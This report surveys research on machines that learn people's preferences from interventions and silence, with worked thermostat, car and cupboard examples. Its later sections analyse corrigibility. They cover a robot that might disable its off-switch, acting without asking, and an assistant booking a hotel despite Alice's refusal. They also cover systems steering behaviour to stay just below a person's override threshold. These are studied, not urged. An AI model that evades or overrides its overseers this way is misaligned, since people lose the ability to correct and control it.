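# Learning human preferences from sparse and costly human interventions

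## What it means to learn from interventions

Learning from interventions is an approach in robotics and machine learning in which a machine works on its own while a person watches, and learns from the times the person steps in. It grew out of imitation learning, in which machines copy recorded human behaviour, and researchers have since applied it to cars, robot arms and software agents that browse the web. People already supervise this way whenever they drive with cruise control. Supervising takes less effort than performing the task, but the machine gets less information to learn from.

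Suppose a household robot loads the dishwasher every evening. About once a week its owner gets up and grabs the arm, perhaps because it is about to put a wine glass next to a cast-iron pan. On the other evenings she leaves it alone. Most robots would learn nothing from the grab. According to Robohub, a robotics news site, standard planning and control software treats a person's push as a disturbance, and the arm resumes its old path once the person lets go. A robot that does learn from the push raises three questions. What can it infer about the owner from one grab and six evenings without one? When does getting up become so much trouble that she stops, and the robot stops learning? And does the robot learn her preferences or those of an average household?

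### Terms

An intervention is an act by which a person stops, overrides or corrects a machine on their own initiative. Silence is a period in which the person could have intervened but did not. An evening when the owner is out is therefore not silence, though a robot that cannot see into the living room has no way to tell the difference. Intervention cost is the effort, attention, time or output that the person loses by stepping in. The person's override threshold is the size of disagreement above which intervening is worth that cost. A mug on the wrong rack may fall below the threshold and the wine glass above it.

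A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The robot starts from a prior policy, which its makers have often copied from many people's behaviour. More broadly, the robot's prior is its beliefs about a person's preferences before that person has intervened. Its default behaviour is what it does for someone it has learned nothing about.

A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome or action is, according to either the person or the training signal. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. Leaving a glass at the edge of the counter doesn't lower the reward at that moment, since nothing has broken, but its action value is low. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), which presents a method for training robots from interventions, gives a similar example. A person will probably stop a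 robot that moves fast towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop, but will more often let it continue if the jar is plastic. The robot makes the same movement in both cases, so the person is reacting to a prediction about what will follow and how bad it would be.

### How interventions differ from other feedback

In a demonstration, the person performs the whole task and the machine copies her. In a rating, she scores what the machine has done, and in a pairwise comparison, she picks the better of two behaviours that someone else presents. All of these can inform the same reward. Mehta and Losey combine demonstrations, corrections and preferences in one formalism by comparing whatever the person supplies with similar movements she could have supplied instead. These methods differ in who decides what the feedback is about. Demonstrations cover the situations a competent person gets into,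 so they miss most of the problems caused by a half-trained robot's own mistakes, which are what prompt interventions.

Machines can also request help, typically when their uncertainty passes some limit, so that a person doesn't have to watch all the time. But a machine won't request help if it makes a mistake while its uncertainty is low. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found a mismatch in simulated driving between such uncertainty estimates and the moments when a human supervisor would take over.

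People choose when to intervene, so the timing of an intervention is itself evidence. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) uses this timing to teach robot arms. People tend to take over when the robot struggles to enter a tight spot in the task and hand control back once it is through, so their interventions show where the hard parts are and how to get past them.

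Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, separated the two kinds of information, using 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They built one set of comparisons from the seconds before each correction, assuming that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person intervened. They built another from the correction itself, assuming that the person preferred the corrected path to the one the robot had planned. Values learned from the seconds before a correction were better at predicting when it would come, with an average error of about 0.94 seconds against 1.18. Values learned from the corrected path were especially good at locating the goal of the task. Both kinds inferred goals about as well for participants whose data had not been used in training, which suggests that much of what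 the model had learned was common to the participants.

Supervisors also usually step in late, so a robot that attributes an intervention only to its last action will often identify the wrong mistake. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models this delay with a supervisor who weighs a window of recent situations and intervenes once the accumulated error passes a threshold, or immediately after a critical error.

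### Stops, takeovers and edits

The simplest intervention is a stop, such as a press on an emergency button. It signals that the behaviour should not continue, but as Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, it leaves open what the machine should have done instead. The informativeness of a pattern of interventions is how tightly it narrows down the behaviour the person wants. A few stops are usually consistent with many behaviours, some of them useless.

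People may also stop an agent when they have more feedback but are unsure how to give it. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), a study of people sharing a workspace with a design agent, users gave verbal instructions when explaining was easier, adjusted details such as spacing by hand when that was easier, and ended the agent's work altogether when they were unsure how to intervene. Treating every stop as strong disapproval would misinterpret those users.

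In a takeover, the person stops the machine and then acts in its place. In the road experiments in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the driver took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button, and everything the driver did in between became an example to copy. A takeover therefore shows what the person did instead, as well as that they objected, but their action is not necessarily the best one. Someone pulling a car out of a skid shows how to recover, which teaches little about ordinary driving. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and the human action had a higher action value than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections.

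Some takeovers express no preference. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 400 browsing tasks that 20 people carried out with a software agent. Participants stepped in when the agent made mistakes or when they had preferences they hadn't stated, such as a brand of toothpaste. They also stepped in to get past captchas and awkward drop-down menus, but those interventions show only that the agent lacks a skill.

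People edit or reject a machine's work after it is finished. When a programmer accepts a block of suggested code and rewrites two lines, the difference between the two versions shows fairly exactly what she was unwilling to keep. Unlike the driver, she also had time to think. But because she saw only the finished code, her edit doesn't show at what point the work started to go wrong. An outright rejection gives even less information, much like a stop that arrives late.

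### What silence can mean

Between interventions lie long stretches in which the person does nothing, and these make up most of the data. The simplest reading takes silence as approval. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, built an algorithm on it. They suppose that a person regards some set of situations and actions as good enough, leaves the robot alone inside that set even where she would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves it. Each run then sorts itself into parts. The robot's early actions count as good enough, its last actions before the takeover count as bad, and the person's own actions are examples to copy. The algorithm fits a score Q to all of this. In their notation Q is a cost, so low is good, and the constraints are:

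- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions the person let pass, where B is a fixed cut-off;
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's actions shortly before a takeover;
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) during a takeover, where a is the person's action and a′ is any other.

Spencer and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car at a sharp right turn, with a human supervisor. A version that learned from takeovers alone, as HG-DAgger does, needed 560 samples to reach collision-free driving, against 1,120 for the version that also used silence. But it weaved, scoring 0.0217 for jerky steering, against 0.0135 for the other version and 0.0114 for the human driver. The takeover data consisted largely of swerves, and the smooth stretches were in the data that HG-DAgger discards. The result is good evidence that a system can learn something from silence under favourable conditions. Here, the researchers had told the supervisor to intervene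 as consistently as possible, with collisions and jerkiness as the criteria.

The owner of a dishwasher robot has no such instructions. If she stays silent, she may approve, but she may also be indifferent, inattentive, unable to intervene, or find intervening too burdensome.

Indifference is the mildest problem. If she does not care which rack the mugs go on, the robot does no harm by leaving them where they are, but it would be wrong to infer that she likes them there.

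Inattention is a more serious problem. *Underload on the Road*, a study of vigilance in partly automated driving, reviews research dating back to work on radar operators in the 1940s. People who watch for rare events miss more of them as time passes. Most of this decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and it is worse when the task is undemanding. A robot that errs once a week creates these conditions, so its owner's silence may become weaker evidence as the robot improves.

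A person may be unable to intervene because they do not see the problem, cannot react in time or do not know what to do about it. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method does not suit settings where the supervisor cannot quickly identify and react to danger. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was making no progress. One experienced participant held back on purpose to give the robot time to explore, then stepped in later because its route was inefficient. For a while, holding back deliberately looks the same as being unable to intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that when intervening takes real effort, a person will do it only when the gap in action value is very large.

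The same silence can even point in opposite directions, depending on the person's habits. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied people who taught a virtual agent by rewarding or punishing its actions. They counted 125 training sessions in which the person mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, 93 with regular feedback of both kinds, 6 in which the person mostly punished, and 3 with hardly any feedback. In their model the probability of silence is

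P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋
P(silence | incorrect) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

where μ₊ is the chance that the trainer gives no response to an action she takes to be correct, μ₋ is the same for an action she takes to be incorrect, and ε is the chance that she misjudges. Take a trainer who mostly rewards, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Silence then has probability 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after an incorrect one, so it is a fairly strong sign of error. Swap μ₊ and μ₋ and it becomes an equally strong sign of success. If the two are equal, silence carries no information.

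Interventions resemble the rare habit of only punishing, since nobody intervenes to praise a robot. Silence therefore suggests approval, but how strongly depends on how reliably the person reacts. If the owner stops 80 per cent of bad placements and never stops a good one, silence is five times as likely after a good placement as after a bad one. If she stops only 5 per cent of bad placements, the probabilities of silence are 1 and 0.95, so silence is almost no evidence that a placement was good. If she intervenes less because she is tired, a robot that still assumes the 80 per cent rate will mistake her silence for approval.

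One person's rate of intervention also changes with experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports usage data from the AI company Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5 to about 9 per cent of work steps. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A step that goes uninterrupted has therefore usually been explicitly approved if the user is a beginner, but an experienced user may never have looked at it.

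### From HG-DAgger to the present

Research on learning from interventions goes back to DAgger, a 2011 imitation-learning algorithm that lets the learner act and asks an expert for the right action in every situation the learner reaches. DAgger addresses a weakness of plain copying, in which small errors carry the machine into situations that no demonstration covered. But it requires constant labelling, and Kelly and colleagues suspected that drivers label badly when they only partly control the car. Their 2018 algorithm, HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), let the person decide when to take over and trained only on what she did while in control. In simulation it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying, as measured by collisions and road departures. In July 2020, Spencer and colleagues treated both stepping in and holding back as feedback. The journal version, *Expert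 Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), describes this as new to research on interventions, although Loftin and colleagues had already drawn inferences from silence in ratings. Korkmaz and Bıyık then based training on an explicit model of the person's decision to step in, and by late 2026 *Q-OIL* was checking such ideas against logs of real supervisors, who tended to intervene when the robot's progress stalled. *UniIntervene++* (2026) moves away from the human gate by training a software agent to decide when to take over, what to do and when to hand control back, while the person remains as an external safety backstop.

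## A machine that its owner pays to override

The owner of the dishwasher robot weighs each mistake against the trouble of getting up. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) formally modeled that comparison in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*. A centaur here is a person and a machine that act together as one decision-maker. Oliehoek describes the work as aiming to adapt quickly to a person's unknown preferences and to help people whose wishes shift over time in ways that defeat their own goals.

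### The rules of the game

At each step, the machine shows the person the action it proposes. If she does nothing, the machine carries it out. If she replaces it with an action of her own, she incurs an intervention cost, c_h, which represents her reasons for wanting the machine to do the work. Someone with a very high c_h relies on the machine too much, while someone with a very low c_h makes little use of it. The machine cannot remove any of her options, so she can override it at every step.

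The designer can also penalize the machine by an amount c_m whenever the person overrides it. In a self-driving car, this discourages the machine from forcing the driver to take the wheel. In an aircraft, the designer might instead reward the machine for safely provoking an override when the pilot's attention drifts.

The person and the machine each have a model of the task, which covers how the world works and how to add up rewards over time. Either model may be wrong, so an override shows only that the two disagree.

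### When the person overrides

To decide whether an override is worth its cost, the person has to guess what the machine will do afterwards. Çelikok and colleagues assume that she is optimistic and expects the machine to act exactly as she would wish from the next step on, so she will not have to override it again.

Let b stand for her beliefs about the current situation and a_m for the machine's proposed action. Q(b, a) is the action value of a by her own reckoning, and V(b) is the action value of her best action. Her options are then:

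- let the machine's action pass, which is worth Q(b, a_m);
- override with some action a, which is worth Q(b, a) − c_h.

If she overrides, she does best to choose her favourite action, which is worth V(b). This holds when every override costs the same, and also when costs differ but leave her favourite action on top. Comparing the two options gives Proposition 3.1 of the paper. The person overrides if and only if

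V(b) − Q(b, a_m) > c_h

The left-hand side is what she loses from one bad step if everything goes well afterwards. The intervention cost is therefore her override threshold. In the general version, c_h is an expected cost, because the cost of stepping in may depend on the situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık later used a probabilistic form, in which a larger gap in value makes an intervention more likely.

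### How the machine learns about the person

The machine is not given the person's model of the task or her cost of overriding. It keeps a large set of candidate people, each with a particular model and cost, and computes in advance when each would override. After every step, it compares these predictions with what the person did and removes the candidates that don't match.

Suppose an action would reduce the value the person receives by 0.2. She would override it under a candidate with an intervention cost of 0.1, but not under one with a cost of 0.3. If she overrides, the machine drops the 0.3 candidate, and if she stays silent, it drops the 0.1 candidate. Because the rule is all-or-nothing, a single override or silence can eliminate a candidate permanently.

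Many candidate preferences lead to identical behavior in every situation the task can produce, so no amount of observation will separate them. The machine doesn't need to separate them to plan within that task, but the differences would matter if a designer used the inferred preferences elsewhere.

To choose an action, the machine simulates many possible futures, each with a person drawn from the remaining candidates. The simulations include what the machine would learn along the way, so it can weigh the information from an override against the override's cost.

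### The driver and the doughnut shop

Çelikok and colleagues tested the model in simulation. In one experiment, a car drives a person through a small grid of streets that contains a vegan restaurant, a noodle café and two doughnut shops. She likes the vegan restaurant best and doughnuts second, and has asked the car to take her to the restaurant. The shortest route runs past a doughnut shop. From a distance she thinks she can resist it, but up close she takes the wheel, stops for a doughnut and later regrets it.

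In the model, she changes her mind because of hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + γt) of its full value. A larger γ means more impatience. For example, with γ = 1 and invented values, a doughnut worth 10 that is six steps away counts for 1.43, and a vegan meal worth 20 that is nine steps away counts for 2. Five steps later, the doughnut counts for 5 and the meal for 4. The machine discounts by a constant factor per step, so its ranking of the two doesn't change as they get closer.

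The simulated driver had γ = 7.5, and the car had to infer both γ and her intervention cost. With a cost of 0.01, she overrode the car whenever she disagreed, and it learned that she would only allow the route to the doughnut shop. With a cost of 0.4 or more, the car could take the shortest route to the vegan restaurant however impatient she was. With a cost of 0.21, the car first tried the shortest route and the driver overrode it. It then took a detour that was two steps longer but avoided the doughnut shop. She allowed this, and her results improved drastically.

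The detour works because stepping in takes effort. The driver would rather save the two steps, but not enough to take the wheel. The machine picked the route to keep her objection below the threshold at which she would step in, so her silence doesn't mean she approves of it.

This helps her only if she really wants the vegan meal, which the machine cannot learn from her overrides. The experiment fixed her ranking of the restaurants in advance, so the machine had to infer only her impatience and her cost of overriding. If a driver sincerely changed her mind on the way, she would make the same override, and the machine would attribute it to impatience. The only evidence against a change of mind is her original request.

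### When one of them is wrong about the world

In another experiment, the simulated person and the machine had the same goal but different beliefs about the environment. An agent moves around a grid, collecting food and repairing a shelter that sometimes collapses. Every move has a 10 per cent chance of going astray. The person believed that diagonal moves always go astray and other moves do so 55 per cent of the time, so she avoided diagonals. Her intervention cost was low, at 0.05.

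The machine inferred her beliefs and her cost of overriding it in about the first 10 of 100 steps. From then on, it proposed diagonal moves where she would tolerate them. It did consistently better than she would have alone, and better than a machine that ignored her and proposed the moves it rated best.

Çelikok and colleagues then swapped the models, so that the person had the correct model of the grid and the machine had the wrong one. The machine ended up performing about as well as the person. Its model was still wrong, but it could predict her overrides, each of which carried a penalty of 0.2 for the machine, and it learned to act in ways that avoided them.

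Disagreement is harder to resolve when neither side can see the whole situation. Çelikok and colleagues give the example of a rover that collects rock samples and measures their quality with a sensor. The sensor works well from afar, and the rover's model reflects this, but the person supervising it thinks the sensor is reliable only right on top of a rock. After a good reading from a distance, the rover assigns a high probability to the rock being good, but the person's estimate barely changes, so she may still refuse to let the rover pick it up. The rover could repeat the measurement until she is convinced, but that can take longer than driving to every rock, in which case persuading her isn't worth the time.

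The people in these experiments were simulated and followed the rule in Proposition 3.1 exactly, and so did the machine's candidate models of them. The results show that a machine can infer a person's cost and bias when it already has the right kind of model of her, but they are not evidence that real people follow the rule.

### A thermostat set to 20 degrees

This worked example is the author's own, with invented numbers. A thermostat sets a home to 20 degrees every day. Across the population, preferred temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, and the thermostat uses this distribution as its prior. A person's daily loss is the square of the gap between the setting and her preferred temperature, so someone who prefers 21 loses 1 a day and someone who prefers 23 loses 9.

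Her ideal setting has a loss of zero, so V − Q equals the squared gap. By Proposition 3.1, she overrides when the squared gap exceeds the cost, or equivalently, when the gap exceeds the square root of the cost.

| Intervention cost | Override threshold | Share who never override | Estimate for a silent person | Standard deviation of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 degree | 38% | 20 | 0.57 |
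| 4 | 2 degrees | 68% | 20 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 4 degrees | 95% | 20 | 1.76 |

If the machine in the middle row knows that the cost is 4, a silent day rules out every preference below 18 or above 22. Within the remaining range, the region of silence, preferences equally far above and below 20, such as 19 and 21, are equally likely. The machine's best estimate therefore stays at 20, but the machine becomes more certain of it.

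The machine learns nothing more after the first silent day, because every candidate who remains would also be silent on every later day. Meanwhile a person who prefers 21.9 degrees loses 3.61 every day. If her threshold varied a little from day to day, as in the probabilistic form of the rule, more silence would narrow the range further, but still around 20 degrees.

An override, by contrast, reveals a person's exact preference, because she turns the dial to the temperature she wants. After one day, the 32 per cent of people furthest from the average have revealed their preferences this way. The other 68 per cent get the average person's temperature, much like chatbot users who accept generic text because explaining what they want takes effort.

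The estimate stays the same only because the default is at the centre of the prior. If the mean preference were 21 and the thermostat still started at 20, a day without an override would lower the estimate from 21 to about 20.3. The machine would treat people's tolerance of the default as evidence that they like it.

The machine learns even less from silence when it doesn't know the cost, because it cannot tell whether the person is comfortable or just finds the dial a nuisance. Suppose it considers costs of 1, 4 and 16 equally likely. One silent day raises the probability of the highest cost from 33 to 47 per cent, since people with high costs are silent more often. The standard deviation falls only from 2 to about 1.4.

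Real thermostats show some of the same patterns. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied 1,263 Californian households over nine years. The largest group, 63.4 per cent, used only the factory's default schedules, and its temperature settings did not drift from year to year. These households probably set up the thermostat at installation and did not go back to it.

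*Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees* reports a randomised experiment in an office building in winter. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the settings people chose by 0.38°C on average, and about two-thirds of that came from the occupants' own behaviour. A 1°C cut had a larger effect than a 2°C cut. This roughly fits the rule, because a smaller change leaves more people below the threshold at which they would adjust the thermostat.

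People sometimes leave a setting alone for reasons unrelated to comfort. *Nudgeable, to a degree*, a study of university residence halls, found that some residents kept the default because they did not believe they could change it. In the centaur model, such a person has an infinite intervention cost.

The worked example also makes overrides look more informative than they are. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, examined thermostats in about 1,400 single-occupant homes. More than half of all manual changes replaced a setting the same person had chosen earlier. Only about 28 per cent of users left the thermostat alone for an hour after adjusting it. People often miss their own preferred temperature on the first try, so treating the first adjustment as exact would be overconfident.

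Data from other households does not easily make up for a shortage of data from one. *Individual Data Sparsity in Smart Thermostat Big Data* used data from more than 100,000 thermostats to try to predict when people would change their settings. It found that a single model for everyone predicted extremely poorly, and that splitting people into too many groups left too little data in each.

### Does the person expect the machine to agree?

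The optimistic person in Proposition 3.1 expects to get her way tomorrow whether or not she overrides today, so she thinks an override benefits her for only one day. It would be strange to keep expecting this after a week with a thermostat that proposes 20 degrees every morning.

Suppose instead that she expects the machine to return to 20 unless she corrects it, and to keep her setting for ten days if she does. She now compares the cost of 4 with ten days of discomfort, and overrides when

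10 × gap² > 4

With foresight, the threshold for overriding falls from 2 degrees to 0.63, and the share of people who never override falls from 68 to 25 per cent, even though turning the dial takes as much effort as before. People use the same kind of foresight when they skip a video they would have enjoyed in order to steer what a recommender shows them next.

So the optimistic assumption predicts too few overrides when a mistake will continue unless someone corrects it, and the prediction can be far off when mistakes build up. Suppose a car drives away from its destination, and each block adds two to the journey, one out and one back. Taking the wheel is as much trouble for the passenger as three blocks of driving. Under the optimistic assumption, she always expects the car to turn round at the next corner, so she never overrides it and the car never arrives.

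The assumption can also predict too many overrides. A person who is optimistic about the machine may override it to make a good move that helps only if the machine follows it up, and the machine may then undo it. Someone who knew the machine better would not intervene. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes the reverse problem in chess, where an AI may override a human player's moves. The strongest move is chosen assuming strong play afterwards, which the human may not manage. When the AI can intervene only once, its best choice is the move with the highest value given how the human will actually play afterwards. In a study with 20 players and 600 games, interventions chosen this way significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players.

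A machine that wrongly assumes optimism will also misestimate the person's cost. Suppose the foresighted owner, whose cost is 4, overrides at a gap of 0.7 degrees. Using the one-day rule, the machine infers that her cost is below 0.49, less than an eighth of the true figure. If she later stops expecting her corrections to last, she will tolerate gaps of up to 2 degrees, but when she doesn't override, the machine will conclude that the setting is within 0.7 degrees of what she wants.

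Data from real thermostats also count against a strict one-step rule, which implies that a person who tolerates a setting at first will keep tolerating it. Kane and Sharma found that people made changes of 2°F after about 30 minutes on average, and changes of 8°F after about 15. *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications* (Sharma, 2025) compared three explanations on 634 thermostats: a fixed comfort zone, a fixed delay, and discomfort that accumulates over time. Accumulating discomfort predicted the timing of overrides best on one statistical measure, and all three did about equally well on another. This support for accumulating discomfort is modest, but it agrees with the finding in *Q-OIL* that robot supervisors react to stalled progress more than to any single bad action.

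If discomfort does accumulate, the region of silence shrinks over time. The machine then learns more from a long silence than it does in the worked example, as long as the person is at home and awake.

Expectations also change with experience. Some electricity companies adjust customers' thermostats automatically when demand is high. In *A data driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response*, the override rate during these events was 12.9 per cent and depended partly on people's earlier experience of them. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier work on corrections set one threshold for everyone, for each user or for each task, and did not consider that the robot's behaviour might change it. The simulated person in the centaur model likewise stays optimistic however often the machine disappoints her, though Çelikok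 and colleagues suggest that future work could study people who learn about the machine.

### Provoking an override on purpose

A machine can also leave the region of silence by itself, by trying a different setting to see whether the person objects. Suppose the thermostat with a cost of 4, used by a person who follows the one-day rule, tries 21 degrees after a silent day at 20. About 22 per cent of the people who were silent before prefer less than 19, so they now override, and the machine learns their exact preferences. For the other 78 per cent, the possible range shrinks to between 19 and 22. Because this range is no longer symmetrical around 20, the estimate moves from 20 to 20.4.

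Counting both discomfort and the effort of overriding, the day of the probe is on average 0.52 worse for a previously silent person than another day at 20. If the machine then acts on what it has learned, she is better off by an average of 0.63 on each later day, so the first of those days more than makes up for the average loss. But a person who wanted 20 degrees all along is worse off by 1 on the day of the probe. Because she stays silent, the machine then sets the temperature to 20.4, and she is slightly worse off every day until it probes in the other direction.

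*The Neural Network House* (Mozer, 1998) describes a converted schoolhouse in Colorado where, in the 1990s, Michael Mozer built a control system that tried to keep the inhabitants comfortable and save energy. The system counted every manual adjustment as discomfort and converted that discomfort into dollars to compare it with the energy bill. When someone first entered a room, the system left the light off. If the person switched it on, the system tried the lowest brightness next time and went higher if the person turned it up. This process took three or four trials. After that, the system occasionally "tested" the inhabitant with a dimmer light, and if nobody complained, it eventually treated the dimmer setting as the best one.

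A system like this learns the point at which a person will intervene, not what she prefers. Suppose a thermostat lowers the temperature a little whenever nobody objects, and its owner prefers 20 degrees and has an override cost of 4. Under the one-day rule, it will settle at 18, where she loses 4 a day, which is not quite enough to make overriding worthwhile. If her override cost were higher, the thermostat would settle at a lower temperature.

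The method is still in use. BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way*, published in 2026, describes a field study of a system that made small changes to the temperature in a university building in Ottawa and learned from whether people adjusted the thermostat. The system counted a change as a success if it used less energy and nobody responded. It saved up to 12.7 per cent of energy in one zone. In another, people preferred warmer conditions, and the system maintained them. This difference shows that it learned something about the people in each zone. But the lack of response in the cooler zone shows only that people found the temperature tolerable enough to leave alone.

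A designer can limit probing by penalizing the machine for it. In the centaur model, the cost c_m does this whenever a probe provokes an override. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which models an AI assistant that helps people with biased beliefs, penalizes the assistant for every hint it gives but not for staying quiet, partly to account for the mental effort hints require of the user. Such a penalty protects people from constant testing, but if the designer sets it too high, the thermostat will stay at 20 degrees and never learn who would have preferred 21.

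## Whether a machine gains from being corrected

In the centaur model, the person can override every step, but many machines can act without giving anyone that chance. A robot can load the dishwasher while its owner is asleep, and a software agent can send an email before its user has seen the draft. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine that serves a person does better by letting her stop it.

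### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's payoff is the value the person receives, and it moves first, with three options:

- act at once and bypass her, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, which yields 0 if she switches the robot off and U if she lets it go ahead.

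Suppose that intervening is free and the person is rational, meaning that she switches the robot off exactly when U is negative. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting can never beat that, and neither can switching off. Because waiting is at least as good for every possible U, it is also at least as good on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's uncertainty. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure that an action is good gains a little by waiting.

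The argument holds only if the person's choice depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot that models the person as a random event with a fixed probability, like a lightning strike. Waiting then yields a mixture of U and 0, so the robot does at least as well by picking the better of the two itself. A robot that treats a push as a disturbance models its owner this way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that the case for deferring fails when a machine treats its goal as settled, because an intervention then carries no information about the goal.

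The off switch is also the robot's only source of information in this game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn U, and then decide.

### When stepping in has a cost

This example and its numbers were invented for this report. A household robot could reorganise the kitchen cupboards, which would be worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and gives her a chance to stop it, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops it whenever she would dislike the result.

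Now suppose each shutdown reduces her utility by c. Under the centaur model's override rule, she stops a bad action only if it would reduce her utility by more than c. As long as c is below 10, waiting yields 6 − 0.4c.

| Cost of a shutdown | Does she stop a bad action? | Value of waiting | Advantage over acting | Chance the action is good if she is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 6 | 4 | 100% |
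| 5 | Yes | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| 9 | Yes | 2.4 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 10 or more | No | 2 | 0 | 60% |

The advantage of waiting shrinks steadily as the cost rises, but her silence remains fully informative until the cost reaches 10 and then becomes uninformative. The change is this sudden only because all mistakes in this example are the same size, unlike in the thermostat example.

A robot that wrongly assumes intervening is free will take its owner's silence for approval. If the owner's cost is really 12, the robot's confidence that she likes the new cupboards rises from 60 to 100 per cent.

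A cost per shutdown never makes waiting worse than acting, since the owner shuts the robot down only when that is better for her than the mistake. But it can make waiting worse than doing nothing. If the chance that she would like the change is only 0.2, waiting yields 2 − 0.8c, and once c passes 2.5 she is better off if the robot never proposes the change. Suppose the 0.2 comes from a survey in which a fifth of customers liked having their cupboards reorganised. The robot then leaves everyone's cupboards alone, and the customers who would have liked the change never get a chance to show it.

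Reading a proposal takes attention even when the owner approves it. If that attention reduces the payoff by k, waiting yields 6 − 0.4c − k, and the robot does better to act without asking once k exceeds 4 − 0.4c, which is 2 when c is 5. Asking gains even less when nearly everyone likes the action. If 99 per cent of owners approve and shutdowns carry no penalty, waiting gains only 0.1 before subtracting k, so the attention needed for even a glance at a screen may outweigh the gain. If the robot then acts without asking, the remaining 1 per cent of owners get an action they dislike.

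*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In it, a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows. "Corrigibility" is the machine's readiness to accept correction. If feedback is costly, the best CIRL machine sometimes acts without asking, although it still stops when told to. The essay gives the example of a home robot that would be practically useless if it asked whether to shut down before picking up each mug.

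The essay also considers a game with many rounds, which creates a different problem. If the person shuts the robot down in the first of 100 rounds, the robot learns that its proposal was bad, but it would lose the other 99 rounds by staying off. It does better to sit out one round and then propose something else. The essay addresses this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without ending the robot's work. A shutdown then means that nothing the robot could do is worth having.

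A designer could try to make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a robot whose designer knows, from market research, how much preferences vary among customers. The robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

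### When the person gets it wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want that car to obey a red button within the toddler's reach. In their analysis, a robot has more reason to defer to a person when the robot is less certain, and less reason when the person is less reliable.

The cupboard example shows how the two trade off. Suppose shutdowns carry no penalty, but the owner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then has an expected payoff of 6 − 10ε, which is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time.

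A more confident machine can tolerate far fewer mistakes in the human's answers. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an AI assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The assistant considers all values from −10 to 90 equally likely for what the booking is worth to her. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5 if her answers are always right. If they are wrong with probability ε, asking yields 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant does better to book without asking when the error rate is above about 1.2 per cent. The errors could come from a bad phone line, or from Alice lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

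Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared waiting to gathering free information. A theorem of the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never makes a rational decision-maker foreseeably worse off. Neth shows that the comparison fails because a machine that defers has to obey the answer, whereas one that gathers information can still choose what to do. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a "no" from Alice would be genuine about 84 per cent of the time. The assistant would still expect to do better by booking the hotel than by obeying her, because she loses only 5 on average if she dislikes it and gains 45 if she likes it.

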